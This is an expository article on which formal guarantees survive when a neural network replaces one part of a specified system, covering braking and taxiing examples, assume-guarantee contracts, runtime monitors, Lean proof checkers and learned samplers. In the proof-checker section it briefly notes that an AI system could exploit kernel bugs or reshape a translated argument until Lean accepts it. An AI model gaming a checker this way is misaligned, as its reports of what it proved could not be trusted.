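# What guarantees survive when a learned network replaces one term of a specified system

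## Systems with one learned part, and what a guarantee about them says

Some engineered systems come with a mathematical proof about their behavior, which may show that a controller never steers a vehicle into an obstacle, that an algorithm settles on the right answer, or that the expected harm from an agent's choices stays under a bound. These proofs rely on a written definition of every part of the system, as an equation, a program or a logical rule. Engineers now often replace one of those parts with a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers that training fits to data. Nobody wrote a definition of the trained function, so a proof that used the old part's definition now has a gap. How much of the proof survives depends on where the gap is and on what anyone can establish about the network.

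### A braking controller with a network in it

A car is travelling at 20 metres per second toward a stationary obstacle. Its brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second, so it needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. A controller applies full brakes as soon as the measured distance falls to 28 metres and keeps them on until the car stops. If the measurement is exact, this calculation proves that the car always stops 3 metres short of the obstacle.

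Now a network estimates the distance from camera images. The braking rule and the brakes are the same, but the earlier calculation used the true distance, and the controller now acts on an estimate. If the estimate never exceeds the true distance by more than 2 metres, the brakes come on by the time the obstacle is 26 metres away, and the car still stops with at least 1 metre to spare. If the estimate can be 5 metres too long, braking may start as late as 23 metres from the obstacle, and the car then hits it at about 5.7 metres per second. Estimates that are too short never cause a crash, but they make the car brake unnecessarily.

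The distance measurement is the *slot*, the place in a specified system where a learned network replaces a term that had a known definition. Everything else (the 28-metre threshold, the rule that braking continues, and the mechanics of the car) is the *specified part*, which people can analyze because equations, code or logic describe it.

An optimizer, like a controller, has a slot when a network chooses its steps. Gradient descent, the standard method for finding the lowest point of a function, moves downhill in proportion to the slope. On the function x², whose slope is 2x, a step of a quarter of the slope takes x to x/2, so every step halves the distance to the minimum. A step equal to the whole slope takes x to −x, so the method jumps back and forth forever. A network trained on many similar problems may pick better steps than a fixed rule would, but ordinary training does not rule out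 bad ones.

The learned term can also be in the objective. A planner that always picks the highest-scoring plan provably picks the best one if the score is a correct formula for what its owner wants. If a network fitted to human ratings replaces that formula, the planner still provably picks the highest-scoring plan, but whether that plan is good depends on how well the network's scores match what the owner wants.

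### Kinds of guarantee

Whether a system is safe and whether it works are separate questions, and a learned network can break one property without affecting the other. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) introduced the standard distinction between *safety* properties (something bad never happens) and *liveness* properties (something good must eventually happen). For the braking car, never hitting the obstacle is a safety property, and eventually reaching its destination is a liveness property.

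In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) defined safety and liveness precisely. They treat a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A property P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite prefix that no continuation can turn into a run in P. P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states can be continued into a run in P. They also proved that every property of single runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

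A finite crash log refutes a safety claim, but no finite log can refute a liveness claim such as "the car eventually arrives", because the car might still arrive later. Alpern and Schneider point out that safety proofs rest on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, while liveness proofs rest on a quantity that cannot keep decreasing forever. The learned network therefore has to preserve the invariant for safety and keep making progress for liveness.

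A small change in wording can turn a liveness property into a safety property. "After the light turns red, the car eventually stops" is a liveness property. With a three-second deadline, it becomes a safety property, because after three seconds anyone can see whether it failed.

*Convergence* is the usual guarantee for optimizers. It means that, for any tolerance, the successive answers eventually come within that tolerance of the right one and stay there. It is a liveness property, because a long run of bad steps can still be followed by convergence. A stated rate of convergence, such as "every step halves the error", is a safety property, because a single step can violate it. A *performance* guarantee bounds a measure such as resource use or accuracy, for example "average fuel use stays within 5% of the best achievable". A bound on an average over many runs falls outside Alpern and Schneider's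 scheme, which classifies runs one at a time.

Safety gets the most attention. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) collected 321 guarantees from 104 papers on cyber-physical systems, which are machines controlled by software. Of the labels they gave those guarantees, 27% were safety, 19% feasibility (a valid plan exists), 18% performance and 3% stability, which includes convergence.

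These guarantees may be worst-case or probabilistic. A worst-case guarantee covers every input in some set, while a probabilistic one holds with at least a stated probability for inputs drawn from a stated distribution. Suppose a distance estimate is within 2 metres of the truth with probability 99.9% per camera frame. At ten frames a second, that still allows an average of 36 bad frames an hour, and the figure doesn't apply to roads unlike those that supplied the data. Li and colleagues mention conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to put error bounds around a model's outputs. Those bounds lose their validity once the data met in use drift away from the held-out data. They also complain, fairly, that papers often describe random disturbances by fixed bounds alone, which leaves readers unable to tell how much certainty the guarantee offers.

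### Contracts and the assume-guarantee rule

To reason about a system with a learned part, engineers use *contracts*, which state what that part and the rest of the system must provide to each other. *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) defines a contract as a pair (A, G), where A is an assumption about a component's surroundings and G is what the component guarantees when A holds. A component implements the contract if it satisfies "A implies G", so if the surroundings violate A, the component satisfies the contract whatever it does.

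Their running example is an emergency-braking system. The vehicle's contract assumes speed commands between 0 and 6 metres per second that fit the current driving mode, and guarantees that the actual speed one step later is within half a metre per second of the command. A supervisor issues the commands, and its contract includes a safety clause (command a stop whenever an obstacle is within 10 metres) and a liveness clause (command motion again and again, forever). The liveness clause depends on assumptions about the surroundings. An earlier version of the case study assumed that urgent hazards keep clearing and that milder warnings keep clearing, but the two could still alternate forever and the car would never move. Narter and colleagues therefore had to assume moments when both are absent.

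No design can avoid assumptions of this sort. Abadi and Lamport (1994) observed in *Open Systems in TLA* that a hostile enough environment will defeat any system.

Contracts combine through a simple rule. Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008), in *Learning to divide and conquer*, write ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ for the claim that whenever component M is part of a system in which A holds, that system also has property P. For two components the rule runs:

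1. ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩
2. ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩
3. Therefore ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P⟩, where ∥ means that the two run together.

Let M₁ be the specified part and M₂ the network. If M₁ has property P whenever A holds, and M₂ satisfies A, then the whole system has P. This follows because M₂ satisfies A by itself and continues to do so inside the larger system, so A holds there and the first premise implies P. For the car, P is "never hits the obstacle" and A is "the estimate never exceeds the true distance by more than 2 metres". The arithmetic in the braking example establishes the first premise. To *discharge* the assumption is to establish the second, by construction, proof, test or monitoring.

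The word "true" in the second line means that the network satisfies A in any surroundings, which hardly any camera network does in fog. More realistically, the network satisfies A under some further condition E on weather and lighting. The rule then gives P under E, which is an assumption about the road rather than the network.

The rule is also complete, meaning that whenever the whole system has P, some A exists that makes both lines true. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove this by taking A to be a full description of M₂. This choice is valid but useless in practice when M₂ is a network with millions of parameters. Completeness doesn't require A to be simpler than the network or easier to check than the conclusion.

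The idea predates its use on learned networks and comes from work on parallel programs, where the number of possible interleavings of steps quickly becomes unmanageable. *Proofs of Networks of Processes* (Misra and Chandy, 1981) gives each message-passing process a pair of assertions and builds proofs about whole networks of processes from those pairs. Cliff Jones did the same for shared-memory programs in the early 1980s. His *rely* condition describes the interference a process must tolerate, and his *guarantee* condition limits what the process may do to the others (*Generalised rely-guarantee concurrency*, 2016). Amir Pnueli extended this style of reasoning to temporal logic, the logic of "always" and "eventually", in the mid-1980s. Components that each assume the other's good behavior need an additional argument, which *Thread-Modular Verification For Shared-Memory Programs* (Flanagan,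 Freund and Qadeer, 2002) supplies by induction over time.

For parallel programs, the rule saved labor, since one could in principle analyze the whole program. A learned component has no readable definition, and the rule is useful there because it confines that difficulty to a single line. The rule also makes maintenance easier. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out that engineers who update a network need not verify the complete system again if they can show that the new network meets the same contracts and interface obligations.

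### From a theorem to an implication

In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) gave an early example of a car that must stop within three seconds of a traffic light turning red. A network classifies the light from camera images. The specified part, brakes and vehicle together, has a contract that if the class is "red", the speed reaches zero within three seconds. For the network, they proposed finding clusters of training images with the same label and proving, for each cluster, that the network gives that label to every input within some radius of the cluster's center.

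The method was tested on networks that give drones turning advice to avoid collisions. It produced proofs for 177 regions of the input space. The proofs ruled out all wrong advice in 125 of these regions and only particular wrong advice in the other 52.

The authors call the resulting evidence conditional, and it has two conditions. First, it covers only inputs inside the regions, so they want a monitor that detects other inputs and triggers a fail-safe response. Second, it assumes that every image in a region labeled "red light" does show a red light. The authors expect this of dense clusters but prove only that the network's label is constant across a region.

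Replacing a term with a network generally adds a premise about the network to the guarantee. "The car never hits the obstacle" becomes "if the network has property A, the car never hits the obstacle". A proved statement of that form is a *conditional guarantee*. The original theorem also had conditions, such as a dry road and working brakes, but nobody designed the network to satisfy the new one. Li and colleagues show formally that a proof establishes something about a model and that assumptions carry the result over to the physical system, so a guarantee whose assumptions fail does not apply to the real machine.

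Small changes to the car can produce each of the four possible outcomes, including cases where the guarantee needs no new premise and cases where no premise is enough for it to hold.

The guarantee can survive unchanged. Suppose the car also has a radar that never overestimates the distance by more than 2 metres, and the controller acts on the shorter of the radar's and the network's distances. The network can then only make the car brake sooner, so the car never hits the obstacle, whatever the network outputs.

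With a cheaper radar that may overestimate the distance by 5 metres, the same arrangement gives a weakened guarantee. The car may hit the obstacle, but never faster than 5.7 metres per second. This bound again holds for every possible network.

Remove the radar and the guarantee is *conditional*: the car never hits the obstacle if the network never overestimates by more than 2 metres.

The guarantee is *lost* if that condition is false, for example because the network mistakes a white truck for open sky and outputs 200 metres. The implication is still a theorem, but it no longer supports any conclusion about this car. A guarantee is also lost in practice if the only condition anyone can state is that the network's estimates are good enough to keep the car from crashing.

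The mathematics can therefore be the same whether a guarantee becomes conditional or is lost, and only facts about the network distinguish the two cases. The outcome also depends on which property is guaranteed. With the good radar, the safety guarantee still holds in full. But if the network outputs 10 metres for every image, the brakes stay on forever, and the guarantee that the car eventually arrives is lost.

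### Two measures of a network's behavior

Li and colleagues found that papers about such systems rarely state explicit assumptions about their networks. This was true for every kind of guarantee, even where implementations commonly used networks. The few assumptions they found typically concerned the network's Lipschitz constant or how training had regularized the network.

The *Lipschitz constant* of a function is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. If a network has a constant of 2 and two inputs differ by 0.1, the outputs differ by at most 0.2. The constant limits how sensitive the output is to changes in the input, but it doesn't limit the error. A network that outputs 100 metres for every image has a Lipschitz constant of 0, yet a car that relies on it will crash because the network gives the same distance however close an obstacle is.

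For networks with random outputs, such as those that sample an action or a sentence, the corresponding measure is often the *KL divergence*, which describes how far one probability distribution, P, departs from another, Q. It is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of P's probability to Q's, and its unit is the nat. The order of the distributions matters. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has a divergence of 0.37 nats from a fair coin, while the fair coin has a divergence of 0.51 nats from the biased one.

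## Finding what the proof needs from the network

The assumption in the braking example, that the network never overestimates the distance by more than 2 metres, came ready-made. Usually someone has to find it. The place to look is the old proof, because it shows exactly where the system relied on the term that the network has replaced. The search has three steps:

1. Write the proof with the slot left open, as if the network could output anything.
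2. Mark each line that uses a property of the old term.
3. Weaken each marked property until the proof would break.

If you stop after the second step, you are left with an assumption such as "the estimate equals the true distance", which no network satisfies and the proof does not need.

### The braking proof with the measurement left open

In this example, a car with weaker brakes than before travels at 20 metres per second toward a stationary obstacle. It can slow down at up to 5 metres per second squared. Every 0.1 seconds, its controller chooses between braking fully and accelerating at 2 metres per second squared.

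If the car accelerates, it covers 2.01 metres before the next decision and reaches 20.2 metres per second. Stopping from that speed takes 20.2²/(2 × 5) = 40.8 metres. Accelerating is therefore safe only with at least 2.01 + 40.8 = 42.8 metres of free road. For speed v, braking b, acceleration A and decision interval ε, the required distance is

v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv).

The first term is the stopping distance at the current speed, here 40 metres. The second is the extra distance that one more interval of acceleration adds, here 2.8 metres. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) uses the same formula for wheeled robots, with a computer-checked proof.

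The formula first came from a proof that left one term unspecified, although no network was involved. In *European Train Control System* (2009), Platzer and Quesel studied the rule that makes a train brake before the end of the track it has permission to use. They left the braking point as an unknown and worked through the train's motion until only a condition on that unknown remained, which the official specification did not contain. They also proved that the condition is necessary, because any braking point that violates it allows a run in which the train breaks its limit. Since a train that never moves would satisfy any safety condition, they proved separately that trains can still reach every point on the track.

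The proof for the car has five lines:

1. At the start, the free road is at least the stopping distance, v²/10.
2. Full braking preserves this, because the free road and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount.
3. Accelerating for 0.1 seconds at 20 metres per second preserves it if the true free road is at least 42.8 metres.
4. The controller accelerates only if the measured free road is at least 42.8 metres, and the measurement equals the true value.
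5. A car with at least its stopping distance ahead of it has not hit the obstacle.

Only line 4 mentions the measurement. Lines 2 and 3 also rely on the obstacle standing still, but that is an assumption about the road, and it stays the same whatever fills the slot. (For a pedestrian walking toward the car at 1.5 metres per second, the ground-robot paper's version for moving obstacles adds 6.2 metres.)

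Line 4 can be weakened to say only that the estimate is within 3 metres of the truth. The proof works again if the controller accelerates only when the estimate is at least 45.8 metres, since the true distance is then at least 42.8 metres. This step doesn't depend on how the network turns images into distances. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) makes the general point that a safety argument has to bound the perception error but can leave the rest of the perception system unmodelled.

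The repaired line uses only one side of the bound, that the estimate is never more than 3 metres too long. If the estimate is too short, the car brakes, and line 2 already covers that case.

Even that requirement is stricter than necessary. With 100 metres of free road, the car can safely accelerate for another 0.1 seconds, so an estimate of 1,000 metres is harmless at that moment. Lines 1 to 3 ensure that the car never has less than 40 metres of free road at this speed. The estimate therefore matters only when the true distance is between 40 and 42.8 metres, and in that range it must stay below 45.8 metres. At 10 metres per second, the range is 10 to 11.4 metres.

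This is the *weakest assumption*, the least that must be true of the network for the system's guarantee to hold. Suppose the true distance is 44 metres and the network outputs 50. The 6-metre error violates the 3-metre bound, but the car is still safe. If the true distance is 41 metres and the network outputs 46, the error is only 5 metres, but the car accelerates. It then has 39 metres left and needs 40.8 to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 4.3 metres per second even if it brakes fully from then on. Every violation inside the band ends in a collision, so no weaker condition would guarantee safety.

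Low average error is neither necessary nor sufficient to satisfy the weakest assumption. A network that is off by 10 metres on average can satisfy it if the large errors happen on open road, but a single output of 60 metres at the wrong moment violates it, even if the average error is half a metre. Engineers may still reasonably prefer the 3-metre bound, which is stronger than the proof needs, because it is easy to understand and testers can check it without knowing the car's speed.

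Underestimates can keep the car from moving, so proving progress requires a separate assumption. If the car should keep moving whenever it has 60 metres of free road, the estimate at that distance must be at least 45.8 metres, so it may be up to 14.2 metres too short.

### Computing the assumption automatically

A person can weaken one line of a five-line proof by hand. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) uses a program to do this for controllers with many states. Its example is an experimental system that keeps an airplane on the center line of an airport taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet estimates the airplane's distance from the center line and the angle of its heading from a camera image. A controller then steers straight, left or right. The airplane must stay within 8 metres of the line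 and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

The analysis covers the controller and the airplane's motion but leaves out the camera and the network. To obtain a finite model, Păsăreanu and colleagues divide the position into three bands (left, center and right, where the center band reaches 2.7 metres to either side) and the heading into three as well. They first suppose perfect estimates and find no errors, so any remaining danger must come from perception. Then they let the estimate be any of the nine combinations at any time, however wrong, and run this algorithm:

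1. Combine the model with an error state, which the system enters whenever it breaks a safety limit.
2. Work backwards from the error state. If the airplane can get from some state into the error state before another estimate arrives, that state counts as an error too, because no estimate can prevent the outcome any more.
3. Merge situations that look the same in terms of the signals the assumption may mention. If any merged situation is an error, the whole group counts as one.
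4. Add a harmless state for sequences of signals that the system never produces, so that the assumption does not restrict them.
5. Delete the error state and every step into it.

The resulting assumption is a small state machine that accepts all the safe sequences of signals and no others. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that when the signals include both true and estimated states, a camera and network keep the airplane within its limits exactly when they satisfy this assumption, so it is the weakest assumption that guarantees safety in that model.

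For TaxiNet, the assumption becomes easy to read once the nine estimates are grouped by the steering command that each one triggers. There are three estimates for each command, and the airplane can reach seven true states:

| True position and heading | Commands that the estimate may trigger |
|---|---|
| Center, straight | Any |
| Center, pointing left | Straight or right |
| Center, pointing right | Straight or left |
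| Left of center, straight | Straight or right |
| Right of center, straight | Straight or left |
| Left of center, pointing left | Right only |
| Right of center, pointing right | Left only |

This result is similar to the braking result. An airplane in the middle of the taxiway and pointing straight ahead stays safe for one step whatever the network estimates. One near the edge and pointing outward needs an estimate that turns it back, but even that estimate may be badly wrong. If the airplane is 6 metres right of the center line and pointing right, the network may place it on the line, provided that it still reports a heading to the right. This 6-metre error is about five times the average position error of 1.2 metres that Pasareanu reports in *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. The assumption allows 39 of the 63 possible pairs of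 true state and estimate, while a perfectly accurate network would produce only 7.

The computation is also feasible for finer models. The coarse model of the controller and airplane has 99 states, and an assumption about only the estimates has 7. With 101 position bands, the model grows to 92,709 states and the assumption to 301. Computing that assumption took 82 seconds on a laptop. The result depends on the model's accuracy, though. In this model, a steering command moves the airplane to a neighboring band or leaves it where it is, and the algorithm doesn't check whether a real airplane behaves that way.

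### Using the assumption in tests and in operation

For testing, Păsăreanu and colleagues turn the assumption into separate rules of the form "if the true state is this, the estimate must be one of these". To check a rule, a tester needs only an image and a record of where the airplane was when the camera took it. The rules are slightly stricter than the full assumption, which applies to whole sequences, and Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that a network that obeys every rule also satisfies the assumption. The industrial partner used the rules to help work out requirements for the network.

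The proof's assumption about the network changes what counts as a failure. Păsăreanu and colleagues list how often TaxiNet confuses each band of position or heading with another. For an airplane right of center and pointing right, multiplying their rates for position and heading gives a completely correct estimate only 31% of the time, but one that triggers the necessary left turn 74% of the time. This calculation treats the two errors as independent, as their own model does. The assumption requires much less than accuracy, yet the network still violates it in about a quarter of these cases. This is one of the two situations where a violation matters most.

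Testers can use such rules because they know the true state, but in operation the airplane has only the network's estimates of it. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore computed the assumption expressed only in terms of these estimates and used it as a monitor. The monitor follows the sequence of TaxiNet's outputs and aborts the maneuver when an output would break the assumption. A model checker, which examines every possible run of a model, confirmed that the monitored system never breaks either safety limit.

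However, the monitor keeps stopping the system. As the run gets longer, the probability that the monitor aborts it tends to 1, although more slowly for a more accurate network. According to Pasareanu's slides, the monitor is safe but prevents the system from operating. The safety guarantee therefore holds even with a poor network, but the system fails to make progress. The guarantee also assumes that stopping is safe, which is plausible for an airplane on a taxiway but false for one in the air.

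### Assumptions about states that nobody can observe

The TaxiNet monitor can work without the true position because, in the model, the airplane starts from a known state and each command takes it to one definite new state. The sequence of estimates determines the commands, so it also determines where the airplane is. The monitor therefore has seven states, one for each true state that the airplane can reach. This is effectively dead reckoning, so the inferred position can be wrong for a real airplane, which drifts from the modeled path.

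Suppose a gust could leave the airplane either right of center and pointing right, or in the center and pointing left. The airplane must turn left in the first state and must not turn left in the second, so no estimate is safe in both. Step 3 of the algorithm would then reject every output. Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge that an assumption stated over fewer signals is more restrictive and can be empty.

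Another solution is to use the assumed error bound to work out the worst case, and have the controller act on that. If the estimate is never more than 3 metres too long, an estimate of 46 metres means that at least 43 metres of road are free. Raising the braking test from 42.8 to 45.8 metres allowed for this error. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) generalizes the idea. Its method takes the network's output, finds the set of true states that could have produced it, and passes the riskiest of them to the controller. The paper proves that the system stays safe if the true state is always in the set.

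They tested this in a driving simulator, where a car had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. With true measurements, the car was safe in all 54 scenarios. With two vision networks supplying the measurements, it was safe in the nine scenarios with clear skies but in none of the 45 with fog or rain. The correction made the car safe in 33 of those 45, and the car took on average only 2.8% longer to finish. In the other 12, according to the logs, the true state had not always been in the set, so the theorem's assumption was false.

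Those failures are unsurprising because Miao and colleagues used a second neural network to learn the sets from data. On held-out data, the sets contained the true state 91.2% of the time. Learning the sets this way replaces the original assumption about the vision networks with one about the second network, and that assumption still has to be proved.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) quantifies this risk. It uses calibration data to replace the network's single estimate with a set of states that contains the true state with a chosen probability. The agent may take only actions already proved safe for every state in the set. The probability applies to a single step, so the paper computes the risk over a whole run separately.

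### Assumptions that are too large to read

A correct assumption may still be useless to the people who must check it. The 301-state machine for the fine-grained TaxiNet model works well as a monitor, but nobody would learn much by reading it. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest grouping outputs that lead to the same command, which reduces the nine estimates in the table above to three groups, one for each command. Their algorithm must also explore the states of the controller and the airplane, and the number of states can grow very quickly as detail is added.

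Large systems have a similar problem with invariants. Dardik and Kang (2025) argue in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* that invariants become large mainly because they must hold after every step of the entire system. They give each component a contract and prove it with a smaller, local invariant. Together, the local invariants form an invariant for the whole system. They used this method, partly by hand, to find an invariant for an industrial database protocol that no existing automatic tool could handle. Their systems contain no networks, but splitting the specified part into components before extracting the assumption may similarly show which component needs what. A stronger assumption that fits in one sentence, such as the 3-metre bound, is often the better choice if the network can meet it.

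### Assumptions that the network does not meet

The algorithm for weakest assumptions does not use the network, so it cannot show whether a given network satisfies the assumption it computes. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes both the network and the safety requirement into account. It uses a *perception contract*, which gives, for each true state, a set of outputs that the network may produce. The network's outputs must fall inside these sets (conformance), and the system must be safe for every output in them (correctness). Larger sets make conformance easier to achieve but correctness harder.

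Their algorithm fits the sets to sampled outputs and calculates where the system could go for any network output in those sets. If some of those paths break the safety requirement, it divides the starting positions into smaller groups, drops the conditions under which the network is least accurate, and fits the sets again. It returns either a contract for a reduced range of conditions or starting positions and conditions for which the system fails.

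Li, Yang and colleagues applied this to a simulated airplane that lands by camera, with varying daylight and sun angle. After 12 rounds they had a contract for part of the range of conditions. The algorithm had removed most of the very dim and very bright conditions, along with a less obvious region of normal daylight where glare hid the runway markings. The airplane met the requirement in all 30 simulated landings under the remaining conditions, but failed in 8 of 10 under the removed ones. For a second set of starting positions, the algorithm returned a combination of position and light for which no contract would work, and all 30 simulated landings there failed.

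The proof requires the network's outputs to fall inside the sets every time, but they did so for only 92.4% of the samples. The proof's assumption is therefore false, so only the simulations support the claim about the real network. One of the 30 successful landings left the region the calculation predicted, though it stayed within the safety limits. The contract is still useful because it identifies the conditions in which to distrust the system.

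*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) points out that when a network fails its contract, the contract gives no indication of how dangerous the system is. This matters for TaxiNet, which puts the heading in the right band for 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. Watson and colleagues measure how often the network produces each estimate in each true state, separately for bright and dark conditions, instead of requiring every estimate to be acceptable. They combine these frequencies with the model of the controller and airplane to calculate the probability of leaving the safe region, even when the order of lighting changes is not known in advance. The resulting guarantee is weaker because it allows some failures, and it adds the assumption that the images used to measure the frequencies resemble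 those the airplane will meet.

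## Guarantees that hold whatever the network outputs

After an engineer finds the assumption that a proof needs, someone still has to show that the network satisfies it, and TaxiNet did not satisfy its assumption. Some systems need no such assumption. For example, if the braking car has a good radar, no output from its network can make it hit the obstacle.

The same idea applies to much more than cars. A specified step checks, corrects or overrides the network's output before it affects the result. The proof, which is usually short, treats the output as an arbitrary value and relies only on the specified step.

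### Proof checkers

Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) describes a formal proof as a mathematical proof checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice, a computer program checks that each step applies a permitted rule to axioms or earlier steps.

If a correct checker accepts a proof written by a network, the theorem follows from the axioms, regardless of what wrote the proof. The first step can use only axioms, and each later step applies a valid rule to statements that already follow from them. By induction, every statement in the proof follows from the axioms, including the last, which is the theorem.

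Mathematicians can therefore accept proofs that no person has read. Hales reports that the 500,000-line formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of combined work. In 2026 Anthropic's AI wrote a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for the proof assistant Lean in 11 days.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a function related to the prime numbers equals zero. The proof is a Lean library of 17 million lines. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Experts had already vetted the definition of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matches that definition, and several checkers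 then accepted the proof.

The exported proof in Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) fills about 62 gigabytes, but one independent checker finished checking it in 28 minutes and another in just over three. The files also show that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. This matters because an author who could add axioms could add the theorem itself as one.

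The argument requires a correct checker, and in July 2026 Lean's checker had a bug. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which holds that any positive integer eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, accepted the disproof even though it was wrong. De Moura (2026), the creator of Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check certain arguments in a definition. A week-old version of Nanoda, an independent checker, had a different bug and also accepted the file.

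Paulson, in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), took this as evidence against relying on a second checker, and he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the main kernel had missed. His objection was fair when he made it on July 30, but two days later de Moura reported that an AI system at OpenAI had found more mistakes in the kernel and that nanoda caught all of them. A second checker does help, although a capable AI system may find a proof that exploits a bug in each. Two of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof address this problem more directly. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, each has been proved never to accept an invalid proof if set theory is sound.

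A correct checker is also useless if the formal statement is wrong. The mathematics blog Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a false version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. It is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake does little harm, since nobody can prove a false statement. A formal statement that is weaker than the intended one is worse, because the checker will accept a valid proof of it even though the intended theorem hasn't been proved.

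Readers can't always tell at a glance what a file proves. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for around 38 of those doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. Checking a statement can also take a lot of work. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on some 5,600 lines of definitions.

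Checking a proof in Lean does not guarantee that the written version is correct either. When an AI system translates a written argument into Lean, it may change the argument until Lean accepts it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that this happened with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The formal theorem is still proved, but a reader who wants to rely on the written steps must check them separately.

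The checker also doesn't guarantee that the network will ever find a proof. If the network outputs only nonsense, a correct checker will still accept no false theorems, but the system will never prove anything.

### Sampling with a learned proposal

Many calculations in statistics and physics need random samples from a distribution p whose formula is known only up to a constant factor. The *Metropolis–Hastings* algorithm produces them by moving from state to state. From the current state x, a proposal rule suggests a new state x′ with probability q(x′|x). The algorithm accepts the suggestion with probability

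A(x → x′) = min(1, p(x′) q(x|x′) / (p(x) q(x′|x))).

If the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm rejects a proposed move from x, it stays at x and counts x again. The target distribution's unknown normalizing constant cancels in the acceptance ratio. A network can supply the proposal rule.

The guarantee is that p is invariant: if the current state has distribution p, so does the next one. To prove it, multiply the probability of being at x by the probability of proposing x′ and then accepting it:

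p(x) q(x′|x) A(x → x′) = min(p(x) q(x′|x), p(x′) q(x|x′)).

For any q, swapping x and x′ leaves the right-hand side unchanged. The probability flowing from x to x′ therefore equals the probability flowing from x′ to x, so every state gains as much as it loses.

Suppose that state A should have probability 75% and state B 25%, but the network proposes B from A 90% of the time and A from B only 10% of the time. Under the formula, the sampler accepts 1 in 27 of the proposed moves to B and all the proposed moves to A. The flow is then 0.75 × 0.9 / 27 = 0.025 from A to B and 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 from B to A, so the correct proportions persist, but the sampler rarely switches states. If the network proposed a switch half the time from either state, the flow would be 0.125 in each direction, five times as much.

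Suppose a worse network never proposes B from A. Then q(B|A) is 0, and the formula rejects every move from B to A. The distribution p is still invariant, but a sampler that starts in A stays there. As *Energy-based models for inverse imaging problems* (2025) notes, invariance alone does not imply that the sampler converges to p. *Generalizing Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with Neural Networks* (2017) also requires that the sampler be able to get from any region to any other and that it not cycle through regions with a fixed period. Whether a sampler with a learned proposal meets these conditions can depend on the network.

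A high acceptance rate does not rule out such a failure. A network might reproduce p perfectly except for a region with 1% of the probability, which it never proposes. If the sampler starts outside that region, every ratio equals 1, so the algorithm accepts every proposal but never samples the region. The samples are then useless for studying any rare failures that occur only there.

Speed also depends on the network. *Metropolis-Hastings view on variational inference and adversarial training* (2018) proves a lower bound on the acceptance rate for networks that draw each proposal independently of the current state. If the KL divergences between the network's distribution and p, taken in both directions, sum to D nats, the acceptance rate is at least 1 − √(D/2). This bound is 80% when D is 0.08 and gives no guarantee when D is 2 or more.

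An engineer can recover a weaker guarantee by using a conventional random proposal, with its own acceptance test, for one step in ten. If the conventional sampler can reach every region, so can the combined sampler, whatever the network outputs. By the standard measure of mixing speed, the combined sampler is at worst about ten times slower than the conventional one alone.

The acceptance formula requires the network to supply q, the probability of each proposal. Some networks can generate proposals but can't compute how probable they were. *Scalable Discrete Diffusion Samplers* (2025) points out that this is true of diffusion models, which build an output through many small random changes, so the usual formula doesn't apply to them. If the formula uses an approximate value of q, the proof no longer holds.

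### Learned Bloom filters

A *Bloom filter* is a compact record of which keys a database contains. It is a row of bits that all start at 0. To store a key, the filter computes several positions from it and sets those bits to 1. To look up a key, it returns "yes" if all of the key's bits are 1. It always returns "yes" for a stored key, because it never resets a bit to 0. It sometimes returns "yes" for other keys by accident, which causes an unnecessary search of the database.

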